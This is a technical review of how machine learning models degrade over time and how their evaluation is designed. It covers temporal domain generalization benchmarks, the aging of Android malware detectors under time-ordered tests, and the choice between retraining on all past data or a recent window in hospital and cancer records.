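αᵢ = (d_max − dᵢ)^r / Σⱼ (d_max − dⱼ)^r

With experts at distances 1, 2 and 4 and r = 1, the shares are 60%, 40% and 0%. With r = 5 they are 88%, 12% and 0%, so a larger r gives the nearest expert a larger share. Liu and colleagues set r to 5 on four datasets, 1 on satellite images and 0.5 on two sets of Flickr photographs. Their list of settings gives these values but no rule for choosing them.

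The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so in the example with weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, TEA could not produce 1.2. It forecasts a position, but the model it produces is always a mixture of models fitted to past data.

### Results for the next, average and worst period

Liu and colleagues tested TEA on four Wild-Time datasets, two versions of CLEAR (the Flickr photographs), and handwritten digits rotated a further 10 degrees in each period. They ran it with all past periods available at once, and again with the periods arriving in sequence, where TEA kept 10% of the data from each period for its fine-tuning. Each cell gives accuracy on the next period, average accuracy over all test periods, and accuracy on the worst test period.

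| Task | Standard training, all at once | TEA, all at once | Standard training, in sequence | TEA, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 89.30 / 88.46 / 86.81 | 97.71 / 95.95 / 94.80 | 96.61 / 94.72 / 93.48 | 97.75 / 95.29 / 94.40 |
| Rotated digits | 98.15 / 92.14 / 83.89 | 98.61 / 94.47 / 88.83 | 98.62 / 92.80 / 84.61 | 98.74 / 93.76 / 87.05 |
| FMoW | 72.43 / 59.76 / 49.85 | 75.63 / 62.45 / 52.45 | 65.52 / 53.99 / 45.23 | 67.87 / 55.21 / 46.27 |
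| CLEAR-10 | 80.83 / 81.20 / 80.83 | 83.53 / 83.16 / 82.43 | 75.90 / 75.82 / 74.83 | 79.20 / 77.87 / 77.43 |
| CLEAR-100 | 63.92 / 63.19 / 62.62 | 67.39 / 66.96 / 66.43 | 56.73 / 55.67 / 54.47 | 58.93 / 58.43 / 57.70 |
| HuffPost | 72.74 / 71.50 / 69.63 | 73.43 / 72.12 / 70.64 | 73.57 / 71.98 / 69.80 | 73.99 / 72.40 / 70.61 |
| arXiv | 57.49 / 52.38 / 49.28 | 59.28 / 55.23 / 52.31 | 56.22 / 52.43 / 49.37 | 57.34 / 54.20 / 51.41 |
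| Mean | 76.41 / 72.66 / 68.99 | 79.37 / 75.76 / 72.56 | 74.74 / 71.06 / 67.40 | 76.26 / 72.45 / 69.27 |

The last row is the plain mean of each column. For standard training, these means differ slightly from some of the overall figures in the paper.

TEA beat standard training in every comparison, by 3.1 points in average accuracy when all data were available and by 1.4 points when they arrived in sequence. It did not always beat the other methods. With all data available, GI was more accurate on Yearbook both on average (96.37) and in the worst period (95.73), although TEA was more accurate in the next period. With data arriving in sequence, TEA had the highest average accuracy only on the two text tasks.

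The same method has the best average and the best worst-period accuracy on all seven tasks in sequence and on six of seven with all data available. The exception is rotated digits, where SWAD, another weight-averaging method, leads TEA by 0.04 points on average but trails it by 3.9 in the worst period. SWAD's figures are almost certainly misprinted. There are three test periods, so if the next-period score is 97.93, the worst is 84.89 and the average is 94.51, accuracy in the remaining period would have to be 100.7%.

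Measuring only next-period accuracy can miss a steep later decline. On FMoW, TEA's accuracy falls from 75.63% in the first test year to 52.45% in its worst, even though the test covers only three years.

TEA's largest gain, 7.5 points on Yearbook, is due in large part to a weak baseline. That baseline, standard training on all the data at once, came last of the ten methods on Yearbook, and standard training on the same years in sequence scored 6.3 points higher. Liu and colleagues also ran TEA with the past periods in shuffled order, which destroys the trend. TEA still scored 95.47% on Yearbook, so about 94% of the gain did not come from forecasting. On FMoW, shuffling cut the score from 62.45% to 60.85% and removed about 60% of the gain, so the order of the periods seems to matter more there. Their tables give no standard deviations, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

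TEA takes about a third more compute to train than standard training, averaged over the tasks. W-Diff took 81 times as much. GI and DRAIN needed too much compute to run in full on the larger datasets, so their low scores there come from reduced versions. LSSAE ran in full on the image tasks and still averaged 48.66% on FMoW, 11 points below standard training.

### Yearbook under different splits

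Standard training averages 79.50% accuracy on Yearbook in Wild-Time and 88.46% in Liu and colleagues' test. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) used another split, and Madaan and colleagues used the updated protocol with a ten-year horizon.

| Standard training in | Period | Training years | Test years | Average | Worst period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
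| Yao and colleagues | 1 year | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 79.50 | 63.09 |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 years | 1930–1993 | 1994–2013 | 88.46 | 86.81 |
| Cai and colleagues | 2 years | 1930–1969 | 1970–2013 | 86.2 | not given |
| Madaan and colleagues | 1 year | up to each cut-off | the next 10 years | 92.10 | 86.67 (mean of window minima) |

Moving the cut-off from 1970 to 1993 makes the test easier. The model trains on 25,433 portraits instead of 14,901, and the test portraits are at most 20 years newer than the training data, down from 43 years. The difficult portraits of the early 1980s also move from the test data to the training data.

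Grouping the years mainly affects the worst-period score. With four-year periods, this score is the lowest of five results, each based on 1,124 to 2,375 portraits, instead of the lowest of Wild-Time's 43 yearly results. Longer periods average a bad year with its neighbours and reduce random variation. The gap between average and worst period shrinks from 16.4 points to 1.7. We can't tell how much of this comes from the grouping and how much from the later cut-off without running the same model under both groupings.

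The papers differ in more than the split. Cai and colleagues tested almost the same years as Yao and colleagues but scored 6.7 points higher, probably because they started from DINOv2, a large image model already trained on other images. On arXiv, Liu and colleagues used training data that ended a year earlier than Yao and colleagues' data, yet scored 6.4 points higher with the same type of network. They made five passes through the training data, while Yao and colleagues' model saw at most 38% of it. On HuffPost, where all three papers used the same years and the same type of network, standard training scored 70.4%, 71.5% and 70.8%.

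Two methods have to be run on the same split to be compared, so TEA's 95.95% on Yearbook can't be compared directly with the best Wild-Time result, 84.25%. The difference is nearly 12 points, but standard training gained 9 points from the change of test alone. Subtracting those 9 points wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the order of the methods also changes. Mixup is 2.8 points below standard training in Wild-Time and 2.7 points above it in Liu and colleagues' test.

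### A test against the latest model

Madaan and colleagues asked whether past models can be combined or extended into a better model for the future. They scored each method by forward transfer, which is accuracy on periods after the training date. Average forward transfer is the updated protocol's average accuracy, and worst-case forward transfer is that protocol's lowest accuracy in each window, averaged over windows. They divided by the actual number of scores, which avoids the error in Wild-Time's printed formula.

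The tasks were Yearbook, HuffPost, arXiv and FMoW, with the same horizons as in Wild-Time, plus text prediction and summary writing on monthly news from 2012 to 2016. The news tasks had a 12-month horizon and used language models with 70 million and 770 million weights.

At each period, the main methods could use only the current period's data and the stored weights of earlier models. The latest model came from fine-tuning the previous one on the current data. Madaan and colleagues compared it with three ways of changing the weights, which are easiest to see with the single weight that went from 0.6 to 0.8 to 1.0:

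- Averaging past models gives 0.8.
- Downscaling multiplies the latest weights by a number α slightly below 1. With α = 0.95, the weight becomes 0.95.
- Extrapolation adds α times the latest change. With α = 1, the weight becomes 1.2.

Averaging and downscaling are forms of interpolation because the result stays between known points, which for downscaling are the latest model and zero. The table gives average and worst-case forward transfer. Standard training had access to all data up to each cut-off.

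| Method | Yearbook | HuffPost | arXiv | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.10 / 86.67 | 69.37 / 66.46 | 42.81 / 38.05 | 32.76 / 27.76 |
| Latest model | 92.64 / 86.86 | 70.59 / 67.73 | 47.34 / 42.97 | 32.27 / 27.96 |
| Downscaling | 92.62 / 86.84 | 70.60 / 67.73 | 47.34 / 42.97 | 32.27 / 28.05 |
| Averaging | 87.34 / 80.65 | 68.84 / 66.15 | 41.10 / 36.19 | 28.57 / 25.33 |
| Extrapolation | 81.83 / 75.32 | 66.27 / 63.07 | 40.72 / 36.85 | 12.51 / 14.70 |
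| EWC | 92.82 / 87.07 | 70.07 / 67.12 | 43.19 / 39.75 | 18.03 / 15.14 |

No method consistently beats the latest model. EWC leads by 0.18 points on Yearbook, well within the variation between runs, and standard training leads by half a point on FMoW. Averaging and extrapolation score lower than the latest model on every task, by both measures. One of the two FMoW figures for extrapolation must be wrong, since the mean of the lowest scores can't exceed the mean of all scores.

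Extrapolation also failed on the news tasks. In a test of summaries over two future years, the latest model had a perplexity of 7.58 and the extrapolated model 9.27. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Downscaling reached 7.56, a very small improvement over the latest model.

Madaan and colleagues argue that extrapolation failed partly because different sets of weights can give the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units in a neural network changes the list of weights but not the output. So the weights can change from year to year for reasons unrelated to the data. In an artificial test where the true relation changed smoothly, extrapolation worked for a linear model, which has one best set of weights, but not for a small neural network.

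### Gains from tuning on future data

Madaan and colleagues describe a way to choose α using only past data. At the end of 2000, for instance, the developer uses the models available in 1999 to build a candidate for 2000 with each value of α, and checks the candidates on held-out data from 2000. The developer then uses the best α in the forecast for 2001 and later.

Choosing α on the later years instead is look-ahead leakage, even if the model never trains on those years. Extrapolation with α = 0 is the same as using the latest model, so a tester who tries many values on the test years, including 0, and reports the best result can never do worse than the latest model, even if the trend is useless. Chance also makes the best result look better than it should. If 30 unrelated settings are equally good and their measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of them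 will look about two points better than it is.

Some of the gain may also be real but unavailable in practice. Madaan and colleagues tuned α on future validation data for news summaries, month by month. The best value, which nobody could have known in advance, kept changing and was often below 1 or even negative, meaning the weights should have moved against their recent trend. An earlier method, Time Vectors (2024), was reported to extrapolate language models successfully, but it used unlabelled future text and tuned its settings on labelled future data. Madaan and colleagues attribute the worse results in their own test to the lack of such data.

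Their downscaling result on news raises a similar question. They used the same value, α = 0.956892, for every month with the smaller language model, which doesn't fit the month-by-month procedure. Unless they chose this value before the first test month, it contains some information from the future. On the Wild-Time tasks, they report that α = 1 was consistently best. In downscaling, α = 1 leaves the latest model unchanged, which explains why the two rows in the table are almost identical.

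### Whether the two papers conflict

Liu and colleagues report that TEA has the best overall accuracy, while Madaan and colleagues conclude that no method reliably beats the latest model. Madaan and colleagues did not test TEA, GI or DRAIN, so their results can't refute those of Liu and colleagues.

The two studies also differ in which periods their models were trained on. Every TEA expert starts from a base model trained on all past periods, and a penalty keeps the experts close together. Madaan and colleagues averaged models from successive periods, and the older ones had not been trained on the newer data. This probably explains why plain averaging lowered their scores by 1.8 to 6.2 points, while an equal average of TEA's experts scored slightly higher over the seven tasks than the expert for the latest period (74.61% against 74.10%).

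TEA's advantage shrank when Liu and colleagues limited its access to old data. They compared it with standard training in sequence, which is close to Madaan and colleagues' latest model because both train on one period after another. When TEA could store 10% of the old data, it beat this baseline on all seven tasks. With 1%, it fell behind on most of the tasks they checked, namely Yearbook (92.78% against 94.72%), FMoW (53.20% against 53.99%) and arXiv (52.17% against 52.43%), and was slightly ahead only on rotated digits. The baseline stored no old data, so part of TEA's lead at 10% may come from seeing old examples again.

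When all past data is available, the closest equivalent to a most recent model is the expert for the last period. Full TEA beats this expert on every task, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. This is the paper's best evidence that combining periods is better than relying on the newest one, but it comes from a single cut-off per dataset, whereas Madaan and colleagues averaged over 74 cut-offs on Yearbook.

Using many cut-offs has a drawback too, because the models for early cut-offs are trained on little data. On FMoW, seven of the ten cut-offs fall between 2002 and 2008, and those years contain only about 17,000 of the 141,696 images. Madaan and colleagues also trained for only 500 steps per year. Their FMoW accuracies of around 32% therefore come from models with little data and little training, and may be a poor guide to which method is best for a well-trained model.

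The results are compatible. An owner who keeps only old models has no good reason to average or extrapolate them. If the owner also has the old data, TEA might add a point or two, but fine-tuning a model on the latest period gives much of that benefit and is worth trying first.

### A comparison on equal terms in 2026

Cai and colleagues compared standard training, the latest model and TEA on the same splits with the same training budgets, along with a forecasting method of their own, LoTiC. It starts from a large pretrained model and leaves its weights W fixed. An existing technique, LoRA, adds a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. LoTiC puts a small square matrix between them that changes with time:

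Correction at time t = B · exp(tM) · A

Training finds B, A and M. The developer gets a model for a future date by putting that date into the formula. M has only 64 entries for each corrected weight matrix, so LoTiC has far less to forecast than DRAIN. Unlike TEA, LoTiC can produce models that are not mixtures of past models.

The table gives average accuracy after the cut-off, converted from error rates.

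| Task and pretrained model | Standard training | Latest model | TEA | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, DINOv2-B | 86.2 | 88.3 | 85.6 | 90.7 |
| Yearbook, DINOv2-L | 87.5 | 89.1 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| HuffPost, DistilBERT | 70.8 | 70.9 | 69.9 | 71.6 |
| HuffPost, Qwen3 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 70.3 | 72.1 |
| HuffPost, LLaMA-3 | 80.7 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 81.0 |
| arXiv, DistilBERT | 45.9 | 43.1 | 46.6 | 48.2 |
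| arXiv, Qwen3 | 46.8 | 45.5 | 48.9 | 51.6 |
| arXiv, LLaMA-3 | 56.5 | 58.2 | 57.2 | 57.4 |

TEA beats the most recent model in four of the eight rows and loses in the other four. On Yearbook, where it had its largest gain in Liu and colleagues' test, it now does worse than standard training. LoTiC beats the most recent model in seven rows, in some by several points. This is the strongest result so far for forecasting on real data.

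The latest model is also a weaker baseline here than in Madaan and colleagues' test. On arXiv with DistilBERT, it beat standard training by 4.5 points in their test but loses to it by 2.8 points here. The two are level in Liu and colleagues' test. Standard training uses data from every past period, so a short training run probably hurts it more. The latest model's lead in Madaan and colleagues' test may therefore partly reflect standard training that stopped too early.

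Cai and colleagues chose their settings on the training years and used no future data for training. But they tested only one cut-off per dataset and reported only averages, so we don't know whether LoTiC also raises accuracy in the worst period. Its success on Yearbook also depends on how it models change over time. Accuracy was 90.7% with the exponential formula but 87.1% with a recurrent network, which is below the latest model's 88.3%. A model's owner in 1969 would have had to choose between the two options without seeing the later portraits.

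## Android malware detection: time order, class balance and decay after training

Malicious apps change over time, partly because their makers want to get past detectors. Harmless apps change too, as developers adopt new Android features. Even so, published detectors often scored nearly perfectly, up to 0.99 out of 1.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) traced much of this success to how researchers ran the tests. Some tests mixed past and future apps, and some contained far more malware than a detector would meet in use. On 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, a detector called Drebin scored 0.91 with a random split but 0.58 when all the test apps were newer than the training apps. Another detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) added two more years of data.

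### Scores with and without time order

These are F1 scores, not accuracies. If 10% of apps are malicious, a program that calls every app harmless is 90% accurate and useless. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of malicious apps that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Kan and colleagues used 259,230 apps from AndroZoo, a public archive of dated Android apps. They labeled the apps with VirusTotal, a service that scans each app with dozens of antivirus programs. An app counted as malicious if at least four programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they left out the cases in between. The dataset has 232,843 harmless and 26,387 malicious apps from January 2014 to December 2018, with about 10% malware in each month. They trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on the next 48 months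 without an update, which is the train-once protocol with one-month periods.

Drebin applies a linear classifier to an app's features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. DeepDrebin applies a neural network to the same features. Kan and colleagues also ran ten-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the apps, divides them into ten parts and tests each part with a model trained on the other nine. Drebin scored 0.85 in cross-validation and 0.47 in time order, while DeepDrebin scored 0.84 and 0.36.

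DeepDrebin's reported F1 of 0.36 is probably too low. Over the 48 months, DeepDrebin missed 13,180 malicious apps and raised 4,711 false alarms. The test data contain about 20,500 malicious apps, so its F1 over the whole test should be about 0.45. The same calculation for Drebin gives 0.47, which matches the reported figure. DeepDrebin's drop in F1 was therefore closer to 39 points than 48.

Random splits overstate a detector's accuracy here because malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a detector trained on one member of a family can often recognize the others. If a malicious app has five relatives in the data, the chance that ten-fold cross-validation puts all five in the same part as the app is about 1 in 100,000, so the detector has almost always trained on at least one relative before it is tested on the app. In use, the first members of a new family have no relatives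 in the training data.

Cross-validation also trains on about 233,000 apps, four times as many as the 2014 data contain, so time order may not explain the whole gap between the two scores. But when Kan and colleagues retrained the detectors every month on all the data available so far, the average monthly scores rose to about 0.8, close to the cross-validation result. Most of the loss therefore came from not retraining the detectors on new data.

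### Three rules for a realistic test

Kan and colleagues require three things of a test:

- **Time order.** Every training app is older than every test app.
- **Matching dates.** In each test period, the harmless and malicious apps come from the same dates.
- **Realistic malware share.** The share of malware in the test data is close to the share in actual use.

The rule about matching dates keeps a detector from learning to separate old apps from new ones instead of malware from harmless apps. If all the malware is older, a model can identify the harmless apps by checking for recently added Android functions. Breaking the rule raised Drebin's time-ordered score from 0.58 to 0.77 in the original study but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 in the extended one.

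Both rules about time depend on reliable dates. Kan and colleagues used the date stored in an app's code file, and for 25,000 apps they confirmed that it matched the date VirusTotal first recorded the app. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, object that attackers can easily change this date and that Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Old malware also reappears years after its creation, so a detector may have to classify it long after the date in the file. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues recommend using the date of publication in the app store instead.

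F1 changes with the malware share even when the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector finds 80% of malicious apps and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. These are its results on 1,000 apps.

| Malware share | Malware found | Malware missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 45 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 25 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
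| 90% | 720 | 180 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

When a larger share of apps is malware, fewer harmless apps can cause false alarms, so precision rises while recall stays at 0.80. The true share for Android is uncertain. Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates from 6% to 18.8% and chose 10%. For the detector in the table, F1 would be 0.62 at 6% and 0.79 at 18.8%, a difference of 17 points from the malware share alone.

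When Tegegn and Rubin (2026) cut the malware share of the test data from 50% to 10% in *The Illusion of Success*, the F1 of six real detectors fell by 19.7% on average and their recall did not change.

The share of malware in the test data affects scores most for detectors that raise many false alarms. Kan and colleagues trained one version of Drebin on data with 90% malware, which made it quick to flag apps. With the data in time order, it scored 0.39 on test data with 10% malware and 0.80 on test data with 90%. The score of the version trained on 10% malware rose only from 0.47 to 0.53, because its main fault was missing malware, and the fraction it misses does not depend on how much malware is in the test data.

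The rule applies only to test data, so a developer can choose the share of malware in the training data. Kan and colleagues chose it using the last four months of 2014, which avoids look-ahead leakage. The best shares were 55% for Drebin and 20% for DeepDrebin. The gains over the four test years were small, one point for Drebin and four or five for DeepDrebin.

### The area under the performance curve

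To sum up the monthly scores, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the score in month k and the test lasts N months, then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. AUT is almost the same as the average of the monthly scores. The only difference is that the first and last months count half as much as the others. A perfect detector has an AUT of 1.

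Like any average, AUT can be equal for two very different histories. Here are two invented detectors over five months.

| Detector | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Collapse | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

For the steady detector, the sum is 0.675 + 0.625 + 0.575 + 0.525 = 2.4. For the detector that collapses, it is 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.55 + 0.25 = 2.4. Dividing each sum by four gives 0.60, but the worst month is 0.50 for the steady detector and 0.20 for the one that collapses.

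Drebin's AUT over the 48 months was 0.50, but its performance rose and fell during that time. Kan and colleagues also computed AUT for each three-month window. It was 0.75 in the first window, 0.31 at the start of the third year, 0.55 in the second-to-last window and 0.14 in the last. The 48-month figure alone does not show that the detector had almost stopped working by the end of 2018.

The length of the test also affects which detector scores higher. DeepDrebin scores 0.64 to Drebin's 0.61 over the first 24 months, but 0.49 to Drebin's 0.50 over all 48. The original study ended after 24 months and found that a neural network withstood change better than the older methods. Kan and colleagues withdrew that conclusion after the longer test.

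Months with very few apps can distort AUT. According to Chow and colleagues, this dataset has only 75 apps from December 2016. If 10% of them were malware, that month's F1 score would depend on about eight malicious apps. Leaving the month out raised the average yearly AUT of another detector, HCC, from 0.46 to 0.49.

Results also depend on the training year. When Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on one year of the same data and tested it on the next, its AUT was 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80 for the four possible training years. MalScan, a detector that analyses which functions in an app call each other, scored 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. A researcher who tested only the last pair of years would have picked MalScan, although Drebin was far better in two of the other three pairs.

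Chow and colleagues therefore propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over several training dates. This is close to the updated protocol's average with a 12-month horizon. Drebin has a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.06, while MalScan has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Unusually good results raise the standard deviation just as unusually bad ones do. MalScan's is high mainly because of one unusually good year, so the reason to avoid MalScan is its low scores in the other years rather than its high standard deviation.

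### What updates gained and what they cost

Kan and colleagues compared three ways to slow the decline. With full retraining, the detector trains each month on every app collected so far. With active learning, people label only the apps whose classification is least certain and add them to the training data. With rejection, the detector never changes, but it sets aside apps with uncertain classifications for someone to check.

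The table gives AUT over 48 months. The time estimates assume that a company can label 80 apps a day by hand, a figure Kan and colleagues take from earlier research.

| Strategy | Apps to label or check | Days of work | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.489 |
| Active learning, 1% of apps | 1,993 | 25 | 0.632 | 0.651 |
| Active learning, 5% | 10,052 | 126 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
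| Active learning, 10% | 20,127 | 252 | 0.705 | 0.753 |
| Active learning, 25% | 50,355 | 629 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Full monthly retraining | 201,490 | 2,519 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Rejection, Drebin | 29,391 | 367 | 0.537 | – |
| Rejection, DeepDrebin | 35,127 | 439 | – | 0.613 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave almost half the benefit of labelling all of them. For Drebin, the first 1,993 labels raised AUT by 0.136, while going from 25% to 100% took another 151,135 labels and added 0.031. Labelling every app by hand would take 2,519 days, longer than the 1,461-day test period. VirusTotal could supply labels automatically, but its verdicts take about a year to settle, so an owner who retrained every month would have had less reliable labels than the ones in this test.

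Over the four years, rejection seems a worse choice than active learning at 10%, because it created more work and its scores were 0.14 to 0.17 lower. Rejection did better over the first 24 months, when DeepDrebin scored 0.779 with it and 0.775 with active learning at 25%. But a detector with rejection is scored only on the apps it accepts, and leaving out difficult cases makes the test easier.

Rejection also depends on the detector being uncertain about the apps it misclassifies. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested ten detectors with monthly updates, as well as four versions of Transcendent, the rejection method that Kan and colleagues used. Setting uncertain apps aside lowered F1 on the remaining apps for all detectors except the four versions of Transcendent and one version of HCC. At every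 labelling budget, the detector with the highest F1 was not the one whose confidence best separated its correct decisions from its errors, so a high F1 score does not show that a detector is suited to rejection.

### Benchmarks over longer periods

Newer benchmarks cover up to 13 years. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, and trained detectors on the apps from 2013 and 2014. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had an F1 score of 97.5% on held-out apps from the training years. Its score averaged 59.5% on apps from 2016 and 2017 and 47.2% on apps from 2018 to 2025. In that last period, it missed 64% of malware on average but raised false alarms on only 1.3% of harmless apps.

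The decline confirms the earlier finding, but its size depends partly on the malware share. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps, but malware makes up about 37% of the total. If the share were 10%, LightGBM's error rates on the training years would give an F1 of about 88% instead of 97.5%. After 2017, the same change would lower its F1 by only about four points, based on its average error rates, because most of its errors were missed malware. The decline would still be large, but several points smaller.

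LightGBM's F1 fell sharply in 2017, recovered from 2019 to 2022 and fell again in 2024. Haque and colleagues had trouble finding enough malware for 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025, so some of the low scores may come from a lower malware share in those years.

The drop in 2017 was at least partly real, because recall fell too. Tegegn and Rubin tested six detectors on ten overlapping splits of Google Play apps from 2011 to 2023, each with two years of training data and two of test data. Detectors trained on apps from 2014 and 2015 found 74.9% of the malware from 2016 but only 31.1% from 2017. In Kan and colleagues' test, Drebin's low scores at the start of the third year also fall in 2017. All three studies drew on AndroZoo, though, so a quirk of the archive could affect them all.

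The decline was much milder in other years. Over the ten splits, recall fell by an average of 12.9 points from the first test year to the second, and in the latest split it rose by 2.1 points. With equal numbers of harmless and malicious test apps, the average F1 of the six detectors ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% across the splits. The same detector could therefore seem to last well or badly depending on the year it was installed.

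Malware detectors still get worse on later apps when they are given more kinds of information about each app. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) combined the usual features from an app's code with records of its behaviour in a test environment and a map of its function calls. With code features alone, LightGBM fell from 91.6% on the training years to 40.3% on the nearer test years and 35.7% on the more distant ones. With the best combination, it scored 92.6%, 39.7% and 47.9% on the same periods. The 12-point gain in the distant years is probably too generous, because Kamol and colleagues report whichever combination did best in each part of the test.

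AUROC fell much less than F1. For the code features, it fell from 98.4% on the training years to 84.0% in the distant years. The detector could still often rank malicious apps above harmless ones, but its fixed alarm threshold no longer suited its scores. Moving the threshold might recover some of the lost F1, and it takes fewer labels than retraining.

A dataset can also hide decay. Tegegn and Rubin repeated their test with malware from another archive, VirusShare, while keeping the harmless apps from AndroZoo. Recall fell by only 2.2 points from the first test year to the second. The malicious apps were on average less than half the size of the harmless ones, so the detectors could tell the two sources apart by traits that had little to do with malicious behaviour and changed little over time. In a more extreme test without time order, Chow and colleagues took malware from one group of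 app stores and harmless apps from another. Drebin scored 0.90 on new apps drawn the same way and 0.08 when they swapped the stores.

Taking malware and harmless apps from different sources may explain why detectors appear to age faster on some benchmarks than on others. Herzog and colleagues found a severe monthly decline on Hypercube, a dataset that Chow and colleagues built from Google Play apps with publication dates and 10% malware. The decline was mild on the apps from 2014 to 2018. They found no decline on APIGraph, which takes most of its malware from VirusShare and nearly all its harmless apps from Google Play. But they also found none on another AndroZoo dataset, so mixed sources cannot be the whole explanation.

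On Hypercube, Herzog and colleagues updated all ten detectors every month with 50, 100, 200 or 400 new labels and tested them over 30 months, up to December 2024. F1 still trended downward for every detector at every budget. The largest budget is about the same as the 10% active-learning budget in Kan and colleagues' test, which raised Drebin's four-year average by 21 points. Updates can thus be worthwhile on average even if the detector still gets worse each year.

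The problem is less severe for some other kinds of file. Kan and colleagues trained a detector for Windows programs on three months of data, and it had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. A detector for malicious PDF files reached 0.97, but that test lasted only ten weeks.

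## Hospital and cancer records: retraining on all past data or on a recent window

In the malware tests, full monthly retraining used every app collected so far. A developer can instead train only on the latest data, because older examples may no longer resemble current ones. But this leaves fewer examples to train on, and medical data are often scarce.

*Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) compares retraining on all past data with retraining on a recent window, using eight sets of medical records. It calls its method EMDOT, short for Evaluation on Medical Datasets Over Time.

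### How EMDOT works

For each possible simulated deployment date, EMDOT trains a model only on patients up to that date. It then tests the model on held-out patients from the last training period and on all patients from every later period. The cancer records run from 1975 to 2013 and the first deployment date is 1978, so one training method produces 36 models and 630 scores on later years. These scores fill every cell of the accuracy table where the test period is later than the training data.

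Zhou and colleagues test on every later period because hospitals may keep a model for a long time. Doctors still use some risk scores that are many years old, so accuracy in the next year alone would not be enough to judge a model.

The score is AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks the patients. Halving every patient's predicted risk would make the predictions wrong but leave the AUROC unchanged.

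Zhou and colleagues also trained models on a random split of data from all periods. In most periods, these models scored higher than any model trained only on the data available by then. Medical researchers rarely check for this gap. Of 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health, 21 ignored time when splitting the data, and the other two were unclear about their method.

### Three choices of training data

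At each deployment date, Zhou and colleagues trained models on three sets of data:

- **All history** contains every period so far.
- **The sliding window** contains only the last four periods, which are years or months depending on the data.
- **Subsampled history** is a random sample of all history, cut to the size of the window.

Subsampled history separates the effect of training on more patients from the effect of including older records. It has as many patients as the recent window, so a difference in accuracy between the two must come from the years covered. A difference between subsampled history and all history must come from the number of patients, since both cover the same years.

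The table compares the window with all history, using logistic regression for the patient records and a neural network for the X-rays.

| Data | What the model predicts | Dates | Examples | Sliding window compared with all history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Five-year survival | 1975–2013, by year | 462,023 | Similar at first, worse at 8 to 22 years |
| Colon cancer | Five-year survival | 1975–2013, by year | 254,112 | Similar throughout |
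| Lung cancer | Five-year survival | 1975–2013, by year | 457,695 | Similar at first, worse at 8 to 22 years |
| COVID-19, US (CDC) | Death | March 2020–May 2022, by month | 941,140 | Better at every staleness |
| COVID-19, southwestern Pennsylvania | Death within 90 days | March 2020–February 2022, by month | 35,293 | Worse |
| Intensive care (MIMIC-IV) | Death in intensive care | 2009–2020, by year | 53,050 | Similar or slightly better in the last training year, worse later |
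| Liver transplant waiting list | Death within 180 days | 2005–2017, by year | 143,709 | Similar or slightly better in the last training year, worse later |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 14 diagnostic labels | 2010–2018, by year | 376,204 | Similar or slightly better in the last training year, worse later |

The two COVID-19 datasets cover nearly the same months but favour opposite choices, probably because they differ in size. An average four-month window has about 2,900 training patients in the Pennsylvania data, of whom about 130 died, and about 112,000 in the national data from the CDC (the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention), of whom about 23,000 died. Cutting the full history to as many patients as the window lowered the Pennsylvania scores but made little difference to the national ones. The national data had so many patients and so few inputs that logistic regression gained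 little from extra data, so using recent data helped more.

Retraining on all past data also beat the recent window on intensive care, liver patients and X-rays, mainly because it used more data. A subsample of the full history did about as badly there as the window. On breast and lung cancer, however, the subsample beat the window at 8 to 22 years with the same number of patients, so the older records helped because they were different from the recent ones.

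### The lung cancer coding changes

Cancer registries record how far a tumour has spread, and they have changed their coding system several times. American registries used a four-digit code for patients diagnosed from 1983 to 1987 and a ten-digit code for those diagnosed from 1988 to 2003. In 2004 they replaced the ten-digit code with other fields.

The AUROC of newly trained lung cancer models jumped in 1983 and again in 1988, as each new code gave the models more information. Models trained in the first years of the four-digit code later lost much of their AUROC. The gain from the ten-digit code lasted until registries stopped using it in 2003, and the AUROC of many models then dropped sharply.

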